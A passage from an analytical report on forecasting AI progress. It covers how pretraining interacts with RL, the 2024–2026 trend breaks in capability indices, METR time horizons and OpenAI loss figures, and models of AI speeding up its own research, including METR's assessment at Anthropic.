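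Akter and colleagues call this a latent effect of high-quality data, but there are other explanations. The second model had already seen the fine-tuning examples during pretraining, so it may have benefited from repetition. The benchmarks used after fine-tuning were also harder, and the models may already have differed on them before fine-tuning. The change in benchmarks also weakens their claim that an early advantage widens at every stage. The second model led a model pretrained without reasoning examples by 11 points after pretraining, 21 after the same fine-tuning and 19 after RL, but each average covers a different set of tests. Giving every model the same tests at every stage would show whether the lead grew.

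Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, had tighter control because they generated all their training data. They gave models with 100 million parameters arithmetic word problems set in different contexts, such as a zoo or a school. Pretraining covered one context thoroughly and included only the simplest problems from another. RL then used both contexts equally. When the second context made up 0 or 0.1 percent of the pretraining data, RL failed to teach the model to solve problems in it. At 1 percent, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 steps. Comparing only 0 and 0.1 percent would have suggested that early exposure made no difference.

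The difficulty of the RL problems mattered too. For a model pretrained on problems of up to 10 steps, RL on problems of 11 to 14 steps improved its ability to solve harder ones. On problems of a familiar length, RL raised the share the model solved on its first attempt but not the share it solved at least once in 128 attempts. Zhang and colleagues also tested mid-training, a stage between pretraining and RL that uses a narrower range of data. With the same total computation, mid-training followed by RL outperformed RL alone by 10.8 percent on the hardest problems.

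Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, turned this dependence into a formula. They pretrained models of 5 million to a billion parameters on human chess games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning, and used RL on chess puzzles, covering 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. The share of puzzles solved on the first attempt, R, followed

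R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, C_RL the computation used for RL and C_ref a fixed reference amount. The function f raises the whole line when pretraining loss is lower. The function g makes the line steeper when there are more pretraining tokens, which is the interaction between pretraining and RL. Suppose a tenfold increase in RL computation adds 4 points after short pretraining and 6 after long pretraining. A forecaster who measured the gain on the model with short pretraining would underestimate the gain on the other by a third.

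For the model with 20 million parameters, the best share of computation to use for RL rose from 5 to 32 percent as total computation grew. A language model with a billion parameters, trained on mathematical text, also had higher scores and steeper gains from RL after longer pretraining.

The measuring scale also affects these results. On easy puzzles, strong models were already close to the maximum score, so their RL gains looked smaller and the benefit of longer pretraining partly disappeared. Shen and colleagues therefore fitted the formula to puzzles of intermediate difficulty. When they counted a puzzle as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, RL barely helped the larger models. This is partly because a model that solves a puzzle 30 percent of the time will almost certainly solve it at least once in 16 independent tries, which leaves almost no room for improvement. But RL also did real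 harm by strengthening some wrong moves on the hardest puzzles.

Shen and colleagues found that longer pretraining helped the later stages, while Springer and colleagues found that it could harm them. The results are compatible because they cover different amounts of pretraining and different kinds of later training. Shen and colleagues' mathematical model was pretrained on at most 200 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the amount at which OLMo-1B began to deteriorate. Springer and colleagues did not test RL. A forecaster who extrapolated the rising RL gains to ten or more times as much pretraining would enter a range where fine-tuning, at least, has made a model of that size worse.

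## Trend breaks in AI capability from 2024 to 2026

From 2024 developers put far more effort into RL, and broad measures of capability began to rise about twice as fast. In early 2026 the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models began to fall several times faster, but the broad measures stayed on the trend they had followed since 2024. Both changes look like trend breaks, meaning lasting changes in the slope of a trend. A forecaster needs to know whether they reflect real progress and whether the new slopes will last.

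### The break in 2024

In 2024, developers began releasing reasoning models, which learn through RL to work on a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI; an index of mathematics benchmarks; METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate; and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code.

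The researchers tested eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. They fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the next six months, recorded the error, then added one more observation and repeated. This method penalizes curves that fit past data closely but forecast badly.

On every measure except WeirdML V2, two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. The growth rate of the best ECI score from any developer increased a little less, nearly doubling. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that this score had grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the earlier rate was probably a little over 7.

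The cause of the trend break is harder to identify than its date. Within the same few months, developers increased their use of RL, let models write out long reasoning, and used more computation for each answer. Epoch AI therefore cannot say how much each change contributed, or whether any of them would have worked as well without the others.

A single straight line gave the best forecasts on WeirdML V2. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent RL has not focused on. The result could mean that the speedup was limited to skills that developers trained directly, since the three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break.

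Several steadily accelerating curves forecast nearly as well as the pair of lines in six-month tests, but those tests are too short to establish which to use for a longer forecast. A line rising 14 points a year gains 7 points in six months, while a curve that starts at the same slope, with the slope increasing by 4 points a year each year, gains 7.5. After two years the gains are 28 and 36, a difference of about seven months of progress at the straight-line rate.

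### How fast time horizons are growing

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled programmers on a set of tasks and has each model attempt the same tasks several times. Models succeed less often on tasks that take the programmers longer. METR fits a curve to each model's success rate, and the model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. GPT-4's time horizon was about 4 minutes.

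The growth rate depends on which models the trend includes. The first two rows below are METR figures cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The third comes from *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's revised estimates. The last column applies each rate to a model with a one-hour horizon.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon two years later |
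|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 13 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 48 hours |
| Most recent models only | About 3.5 months | About 10-fold | 100 hours |

The faster rate could also be temporary. A comment in *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that horizons accelerated because developers were rapidly scaling up RL until it used about as much computation as pretraining. After that, RL can grow only as fast as total computation. If horizons doubled every 131 days for 18 months and then went back to doubling every 196 days, they would stay about nine months ahead of the old trend.

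METR's chart ends with Claude Mythos in May 2026, and its longest tasks take people about 30 hours. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. It also uses a second scale, the METR Capability Index (MCI).

Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans affect the length of the horizons more than their growth rate. METR bases some of these estimates on few successful attempts and others on an expert's judgment. ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between programmers would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3 but leave the doubling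 time the same. At a doubling time of 131 days, that error would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by about five months.

If stronger programmers worked on the harder tasks, METR's times for those tasks are too short, and its chart understates how fast horizons have grown. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

METR's method also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) drops this assumption and estimates the relationship from 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty hardly changed as human time increased from 2 to 30 minutes but rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.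 On tasks left out of the fitting, the paper's method predicted success better than the standard one on all 12 scores.

The exponential trend remains after the correction. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's overall ability on the tasks without converting it to hours. Once rescaled, these estimates almost exactly match the horizons from the standard method. The chart therefore seems to track ability on METR's tasks well, but task length less well in the middle of its range. Extending it past 30 hours requires assuming that difficulty keeps rising steadily with the time a task takes humans, which the flat stretch makes doubtful.

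The Effective Altruism Forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* objects more broadly that, as with IQ, the size of a step on the ECI depends on modeling assumptions, and that people design benchmarks around the models of the day. The 2024 acceleration in the ECI and in time horizons could therefore reflect the same artifact. The two measures overlap in subject matter, so they are not independent confirmation. But a real speedup of uncertain size seems more likely, because an explanation based on an artifact would also have to account for why reasoning models follow a different trend from other models released in the same months.

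### OpenAI's loss figures

Pretraining loss avoids some of these problems because nobody has to choose tasks or judge their difficulty. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. Each model predicted the same held-out text, taken from the company's own code. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If a model gives one such token a probability of 0.5 and the next 0.25, the losses are 0.69 and 1.39, and their average is 1.04.

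The losses below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the number of equally likely continuations that would leave a model just as uncertain.

| Model or range | Loss | Equally likely continuations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
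| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) fits two connected straight lines to the loss data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast. Other fits give a ratio between four and ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

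The slope of 0.022 is an average over a very uneven period. At that rate, loss falls by 0.07 to 0.09 between 2022 and February 2026, about as much as the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that GPT-5.2, almost three years newer than GPT-4, had barely improved on it. The larger GPT-4.5 did better, but OpenAI's record still looks more like a plateau in loss followed by a steep fall than slow progress that sped up.

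The choice of slope greatly changes a forecast. Loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months at the newer rate, compared with 2.7 years at the older one.

### Explanations for the faster fall

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the break doesn't require faster research. By this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then train several larger models in quick succession with computing capacity it had already built up. gw calls this the null hypothesis and faults Cotra and Denain for leaving it out.

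A rough calculation suggests that such a backlog could be large enough. Suppose loss cannot fall below 0.40 and, as in the small-model experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, a tenfold increase in computation removes about 19 percent of the excess above that floor. At the new rate, loss falls by 0.117 in nine months. A drop of that size from 0.90 takes about 18 times as much effective computation, which is computation multiplied by any gain in efficiency. If efficiency had tripled in each of two years and none of those gains had reached a finished model, the backlog would supply a factor of 9, and a training run twice as large would supply the remaining factor of 2. All of these inputs are guesses for OpenAI's models, but none is extreme.

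If gw is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. The fruit fly line vg 4 also leveled off after its late acceleration.

Researchers may instead be finding improvements faster than before. Under standard scaling laws, steady growth in computation reduces loss by less and less, because each tenfold increase removes the same share of the remaining excess loss. The observed acceleration therefore requires much faster growth in computation, efficiency or both. In the example above, reducing loss by 0.022 in a year takes 1.6 times as much effective computation, while reducing it by 0.156 takes about 56 times as much.

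Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training computation instead of dates. If the 2026 models lay on the same curve as the earlier ones, larger training runs would explain the break. If they lay below it, efficiency would have improved as well. The plot would not show whether the efficiency improvements were recent or had accumulated earlier, because that depends on when researchers found them.

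AI assistance could have sped up the research, but it is a better explanation for the later part of the fall than for its start. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, guesses that better pretraining methods take three to six months to affect finished models. If so, AI would have had to contribute substantially between about August and November 2025 to affect a model from February 2026, and coding agents were weaker then than in 2026.

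Part of the break could also come from the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for GPT-4o's new tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. If the new tokenizer divided the same code into 4 percent fewer tokens, each token would carry more information, and the loss of an equally good model would rise from 0.90 to about 0.94. That would cancel more than a year and a half of progress at the earlier rate. An uncorrected change would make the years before 2026 look too flat and inflate the ratio of seven, but it could not cause a fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

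The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects that the shape of the graph is an artifact, and OpenAI concedes that the test set is small. A small set makes the level of the loss uncertain but affects comparisons less, because every model predicts the same text. The problem would be more serious if newer models had trained on more code resembling OpenAI's own, because their loss would then have fallen faster on the test set than on other text.

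Data from a second company help separate these explanations. Kaplan (2026) responded to OpenAI by releasing Anthropic's loss curve on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than in OpenAI's. The change may be less clear partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies use different test sets, so their figures are not directly comparable.

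This pattern supports gw's explanation for much of the OpenAI break, because OpenAI's loss had stalled and then fell more sharply than Anthropic's. If the acceleration at Anthropic is real, it must have another cause, since neither OpenAI's backlog nor a fault in its test set could have produced it. Faster research, AI assistance and larger training runs all remain possible.

### Why loss and capability can separate

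GPT-4o and o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model, have about the same pretraining loss but ECI scores of 127 and 149. That difference equals about a year and a half of progress at the post-2024 rate. Pretraining loss does not reflect it because, as Kaplan points out, pretraining loss does not depend on RL. A forecaster who followed only OpenAI's loss would have seen almost no progress in 2024 and 2025, just as ECI scores began rising faster.

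In 2026, by contrast, loss fell much faster, but METR finds no corresponding break in the ECI or the MCI. In a research note of December 5, which Techkoll summarizes, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggest that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. A model that reasons effectively for thousands of tokens can outscore one that gains little from them, even if both predict text equally well. The ECI and the MCI let models use output tokens flexibly, so their scores reflect both this skill and better pretraining. The researchers think the balance between the two has changed over time in OpenAI's models.

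Suppose that each fall of 0.022 in loss adds 1 point to the ECI. Before 2026, pretraining would have added 1 point a year, and better use of output, through RL and long reasoning, would have added the other 13. At the new rate, pretraining adds 7 points a year. If the ECI still rises by 14, better use of output now adds 7. On these numbers, METR's explanation implies that gains from RL and long reasoning slowed at about the time that gains from pretraining sped up. This could have happened if OpenAI moved people and computation back to pretraining, but the loss data cannot confirm that it did.

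The Illinois High Oil strain similarly kept gaining because a rising selection differential made up for most of a large fall in heritability. A forecaster who extends the ECI line assumes that changes in its components will keep offsetting each other. The ECI could soon accelerate if gains from extra output have slowed only temporarily, but it could slow if those gains are running out while OpenAI works through a backlog in pretraining.

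METR's explanation is a hypothesis that researchers could test by limiting old and new models to the same small amount of output. If it is correct, better pretraining should then produce a visible break in the trend in 2026. If no break appeared, it would be more likely that the loss figures overstate progress or that the benchmarks are insensitive to it.

### One speedup at each company

In a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread started in 2024, nostalgebraist compares each company's best ECI scores over time. The slope of OpenAI's scores roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's slope did not change then but roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company's progress was close to a straight line before and after its break.

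Many people attribute the first break to RL and the second to AI coding agents that help with research. nostalgebraist suggests that the second could be the same RL speedup, reaching Anthropic about a year later. If AI assistance had added a second acceleration to the first, the industry's best scores might now be rising four times as fast as before 2024.

Suppose OpenAI's best score rises by 7 points a year until 2024 and 14 afterward, while Anthropic's rises by 8 until late 2025 and 16 afterward. The industry's best score follows OpenAI's until Anthropic catches up and then follows Anthropic's, so it rises by about 7 points a year, then 14, then 16. Anthropic's rate of progress doubles, but the industry's increases only from 14 to 16 when Anthropic takes the lead. This would explain how Anthropic could have a break in late 2025 without a large one in the overall ECI.

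The clearest refutation of the argument would be a second lasting speedup at either company, since each can scale up RL from a low base only once. Internal records could also show that Anthropic expanded RL as early as OpenAI did, in which case RL would not explain why Anthropic's speedup came later. dprkay suspects that RL's share of training computation may now be too high to double again. If Anthropic's progress kept accelerating after that share stopped growing, RL would be an unlikely cause.

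Some evidence already points the other way. According to Davidson's summary in *Updates from METR report* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes most of a roughly twofold speedup in R&D there to AI. But dprkay found that the published scores also fit a sudden jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. A jump from a larger model is a one-time gain, so a forecaster who treated it as part of the slope would overestimate later progress.

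The RL explanation also leaves out the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which RL cannot have caused directly. If better pretraining eventually raises OpenAI's ECI slope again, nostalgebraist's argument could still be right about 2024 and 2025, but a forecast of steady progress based on it would be too low.

### How forecasters did

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts in October. Superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Most of the AI forecasts were therefore too low, unlike Leng's predictions for maize, which were mostly too high.

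Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. The companies had reached $100 billion by July, by Todd's count, at least five months earlier than forecast. Todd was more optimistic than most but predicted that models would score only 32 percent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They had reached 94 percent by September.

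The FrontierMath and revenue misses are hard to compare, although the FrontierMath miss looks larger. Revenue depends on prices and customers as well as model ability. Near the middle of a benchmark's S-shaped curve, a moderate error about ability can become an error of 60 percentage points. A forecaster who judged the models' ability correctly but slightly overestimated the benchmark's difficulty could have missed by as much.

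Extending the ECI line from late 2024 would have worked fairly well over much of the same period, since METR finds no new break in the index in 2026. But an ECI forecast does not show which mathematics problems a model will solve or how much customers will pay for it. Loss forecasts have the same limitation. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of OpenAI's loss.

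## AI that speeds up AI research: forecasting a feedback loop

If AI models speed up the research that improves them, past progress becomes a less reliable guide to future progress, because each gain increases the research effort behind the next. Dairy breeders faced a milder version of this problem with genomic selection. Forecasters have to estimate how much AI speeds up research now and whether that effect will grow with each round of improvement.

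### The three stages of the loop

Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, divides the loop into three stages. More capable models supply more research labor. More labor raises total research effort, though a shortage of computing power for experiments can limit the increase. More effort then produces more capable models.

The returns parameter, r, describes the step from effort to capability. Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives a common way to estimate it:

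r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Algorithmic efficiency grows with each compute efficiency gain. If it doubles twice while research inputs double once, r is 2.

In the simplest model, AI does all the research and the hardware stays fixed. Let E be the total research effort to date and A the algorithmic efficiency, with A proportional to E^r. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so monthly effort is proportional to A. Each time E doubles, the next doubling requires twice as much effort, while monthly effort grows by a factor of 2^r. Each doubling therefore takes less time than the last if r is above 1 and more time if r is below 1.

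The table assumes that the first doubling of efficiency takes four months.

| r | Time for each further doubling | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 11% shorter than the last | 25 months |
| 1.0 | Unchanged | 40 months |
| 0.91 | 7% longer than the last | 56 months |

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses the term "software intelligence explosion" to mean very rapid AI progress that comes from better software alone and so does not require new chips.

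AI could speed up research a great deal without causing such an explosion. Davidson expects progress to be two to three times as fast once AI research is fully automated, even if progress never accelerates further. So even a large measured speedup does not show that r is above 1.

### METR's measurements at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence of a current speedup comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

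METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| AECI, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
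| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

METR says the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speedup, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. The guess applies to the current speedup, and METR thinks other factors probably contributed when progress began to accelerate in late 2025. Hiring may be one of them. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned hiring, and one of the two called it the biggest factor.

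Outsiders cannot check the 80 percent figure. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it might not settle the question.

The published scores also fit dprkay's jump at the larger Mythos models followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. If the steeper slope starts ten weeks later, to give researchers time to benefit from the new model, the factor rises to 1.69. A jump with no change in slope does not fit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models could support it, but finds that Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out.

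The choice between the two fits makes fairly little difference to a one-year forecast. If the AECI used to rise by 15 points a year, the forecast is a gain of about 29 points with METR's factor of 1.9 and about 24 with dprkay's 1.63. The date of the speedup matters more for assessing the feedback loop. dprkay suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and only recently reached 2 times. A pace that was still rising would be better evidence of a strengthening loop than a single step up, but a few noisy scores are not enough to distinguish the two.

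Mowshowitz reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to increase the pace by only 15 to 30 percent in 2026. METR's central estimate of the increase is about 80 percent, roughly three to five times as much. The bottom of METR's range would put the increase at about 24 percent, which is within Greenblatt's range. So his forecast was probably too low, but the public evidence does not rule it out.

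Anthropic's own public risk report from August also seems to have understated the acceleration, according to a METR finding reported by Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by July 15, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

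### From faster labor to faster progress

AI has to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two to double the pace of progress, for reasons Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic assessment.

Suppose training computation and algorithmic efficiency each used to account for half of AI progress, and training computation keeps growing at its old rate. To double the overall rate of progress, efficiency must improve three times as fast, because 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. Researchers also need computation to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and experiment computation matter equally, so if experiment computation grows no faster, the pace of efficiency improvements rises only with the square root of labor. Tripling that pace takes nine times as much labor.

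The next table applies the same assumptions to METR's range and to dprkay's fit.

| Pace of capability progress | Required pace of efficiency improvements | Required increase in labor |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6-fold |
| 1.63 | 2.3 | 5-fold |
| 2 | 3 | 9-fold |
| 3 | 5 | 25-fold |

Faster progress also uses up easy improvements sooner, so sustaining the new pace takes even more labor. Allowing for this, Cotra guesses that the current increase is about tenfold and notes that Anthropic staff informally report a factor of about 12.

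The agreement only weakly supports either figure. METR's range for the pace is fairly narrow, but it corresponds to 2.6 to 25 times as much labor. People reporting on their own work can also mistake more activity for more progress. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were contributing eight times as many lines of code a day as before, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain.

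OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's AI agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23 percent in March. The rate varied greatly with the kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

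These success rates do not translate directly into a speedup. Consider a project with ten hours of checking training runs and ten hours of inference coding. If agents instantly did 79 percent of the first and 25 percent of the second, people would still have 2.1 + 7.5 = 9.6 hours of work, and the project would go about twice as fast. If agents did all of the checking, it would still go only 2.7 times as fast. Both estimates are too high because they ignore the time people spend reviewing the agents' work and recovering from their failures.

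In September OpenAI cautioned that research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress would probably grow more slowly than its measures of agent use. People still set OpenAI's research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

### How scale-dependent improvements inflate r

Companies have measured their efficiency gains while also increasing their training compute. Some of the improvements help more at larger scales, so part of the gain from them would disappear on fixed hardware.

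Davidson illustrates the bias with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ operations and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. Training a model as good as the 2026 one with 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ operations. The measured efficiency gain is therefore 10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3.3.

To hold computation fixed, the company would train another model with the 2026 methods but only 10²⁵ operations. Matching this smaller model with the 2025 methods takes 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, so the gain is only a factor of 2.5.

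The correction uses logarithms because r is a ratio of growth rates. The natural logarithm of 3.3 is about 1.20 and that of 2.5 is about 0.92, so about 76 percent of the measured growth remains. This lowers an r of 1.2 to about 0.91. In the earlier table, the time for ten doublings then rises from 25 to 56 months, and the forecast changes from accelerating to slowing progress.

Davidson still expects the real correction to be small. He thinks companies probably compare new methods with old ones every few months, and training computation grows little in that time. If the company in the example made four comparisons a year, and each quarter's improvements depended equally on scale, the inflation would be about a quarter as large, and an r of 1.2 would fall only to about 1.1.

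This reasoning works for a company that measures often, but most outside forecasters have only estimates that cover many years. Over the period that Gundlach and colleagues studied, most of the gain came from scale-dependent changes, so an r calculated from those years could need a far larger correction. Davidson asks companies to publish how their new methods perform at the previous year's scale, which would let outsiders make the correction.

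Some future improvements may also work only at scales nobody has yet reached, and frequent measurement does not address this problem. Davidson accepts that progress on fixed hardware could be much slower if it depends on many such improvements.

### When computation limits the researchers

If twice as many AI researchers share the same chips, each can run only half as many experiments. The simplest model leaves out this limit and assumes that they do twice as much useful research. A fuller model gives each of the three stages of the loop its own number. Let a be the number of doublings of useful labor that come from one doubling of algorithmic efficiency, b the number of doublings of research effort that come from one doubling of labor, and r the number of doublings of efficiency that come from one doubling of research effort. With hardware fixed, progress accelerates if a × b × r is above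 1.

| Assumptions | a | b | r | a × b × r | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest model | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Accelerates |
| Computation matters as much as labor | 1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | Slows |
| The same, but better models also do better work | 2 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Accelerates |
| The same, with r corrected for scale | 2 | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.91 | Slows |

Cotra assumes that labor and computation matter equally, which makes b 0.5. The loop then accelerates only if r is above 2, or if better models do much better work in addition to running in greater numbers. More efficient training would offset part of the shortage by reducing the computation each experiment needs.

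Davidson revised his view of all three stages after reading METR's assessment. He now thinks that capability yields much more labor than he had believed. He also rejects the strongest bottleneck view, that the slower-growing input sets the pace, because research sped up without faster growth in computation. He thinks the most plausible version of the bottleneck argument is that a bottleneck could still appear later, as labor continues to outgrow computation.

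He only slightly raised his estimate of how much capability a given increase in effort produces. He argues that anyone who doubts AI's role in the recent speedup should raise theirs more, since a smaller increase in effort must then have produced the same progress. This holds only if the extra progress will recur. If it came from a one-time expansion of RL, as nostalgebraist suggests, or from the jump to a larger model, it is weak evidence of the returns to further effort.

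The history of algorithms gives the bottleneck argument some support. In a literature review and small-scale tests published by Epoch AI, a University of Chicago team found that the largest advances needed large amounts of computation to develop and validate. An automated researcher with little computation for experiments might therefore miss them. In another of Davidson's invented examples, an improvement gives a gain of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and 4 at 10²⁵. A thousand AI researchers testing ideas at the smaller scale could easily discard it as a minor change. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) discusses this problem and data shortages among several that might stop the loop.

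Agents are also expensive to run. dprkay estimates from OpenAI's data that daily spending by a researcher at the 90th percentile of use doubled between July 10 and August 15, 2026, to $7,500. Even if the true cost is a tenth of that, dprkay thinks only a few more doublings are affordable, though cheaper models could delay the limit. Running agents also takes up chips that researchers could otherwise use for experiments.

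Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found nothing obvious that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data, so its finding is more informative than an outsider's guess, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. Even a year without a bottleneck would be too short to show that the feedback loop can run through many rounds.

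### Work without quick feedback

Models are easiest to train on tasks that a program can score immediately. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and scores on the benchmarks behind it may rise quickly while other research skills improve slowly. As agents take over the work that is easy to check, the remaining work depends more on choosing problems and judging uncertain results. Each further gain in benchmark scores could then add a smaller amount of useful research labor, which would lower a.

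张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from recursive self-improvement?") summarizes a discussion of this problem among three AI researchers. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, described a recurring pattern in which a new model impresses people at first but seems dull after some use. He attributed this pattern to weak judgment in research and engineering, and thought it might repeat more often than people expect.

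Charlie O'Neill of Baseten distinguished research with a measurable goal from science whose goal nobody can state in advance. His example of the second kind was the decision to train GPT to predict text while DeepMind was trying to reach intelligence through games. No amount of optimizing game-playing AI would have led to that decision. Beren Millidge of Zyphra argued that a self-sustaining loop needs AI that can set a goal, pursue it, judge the result and choose the next goal, over many rounds, without going off course.

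AI could still be very useful to researchers. The three found it quite credible that it would make them ten times as productive within two years. But the loop they describe still depends on people for its direction, and human judgment does not improve that fast.

METR found the same dependence at Anthropic. Chan and Huamani report that AI there could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life" that suggested this might change soon. Patel (2026), a podcaster, also accepts in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that models are less productive because they lack some learning abilities, but still expects superintelligence by 2030.

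### Erdil's case for longer odds

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that a software feedback loop could happen but doubts that it will run far enough to transform AI within a few years. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records his debate with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. Erdil gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that, within three years, AI would improve its own algorithms by many orders of magnitude and compress about ten years of progress into six months. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to become fully automated in 2027.

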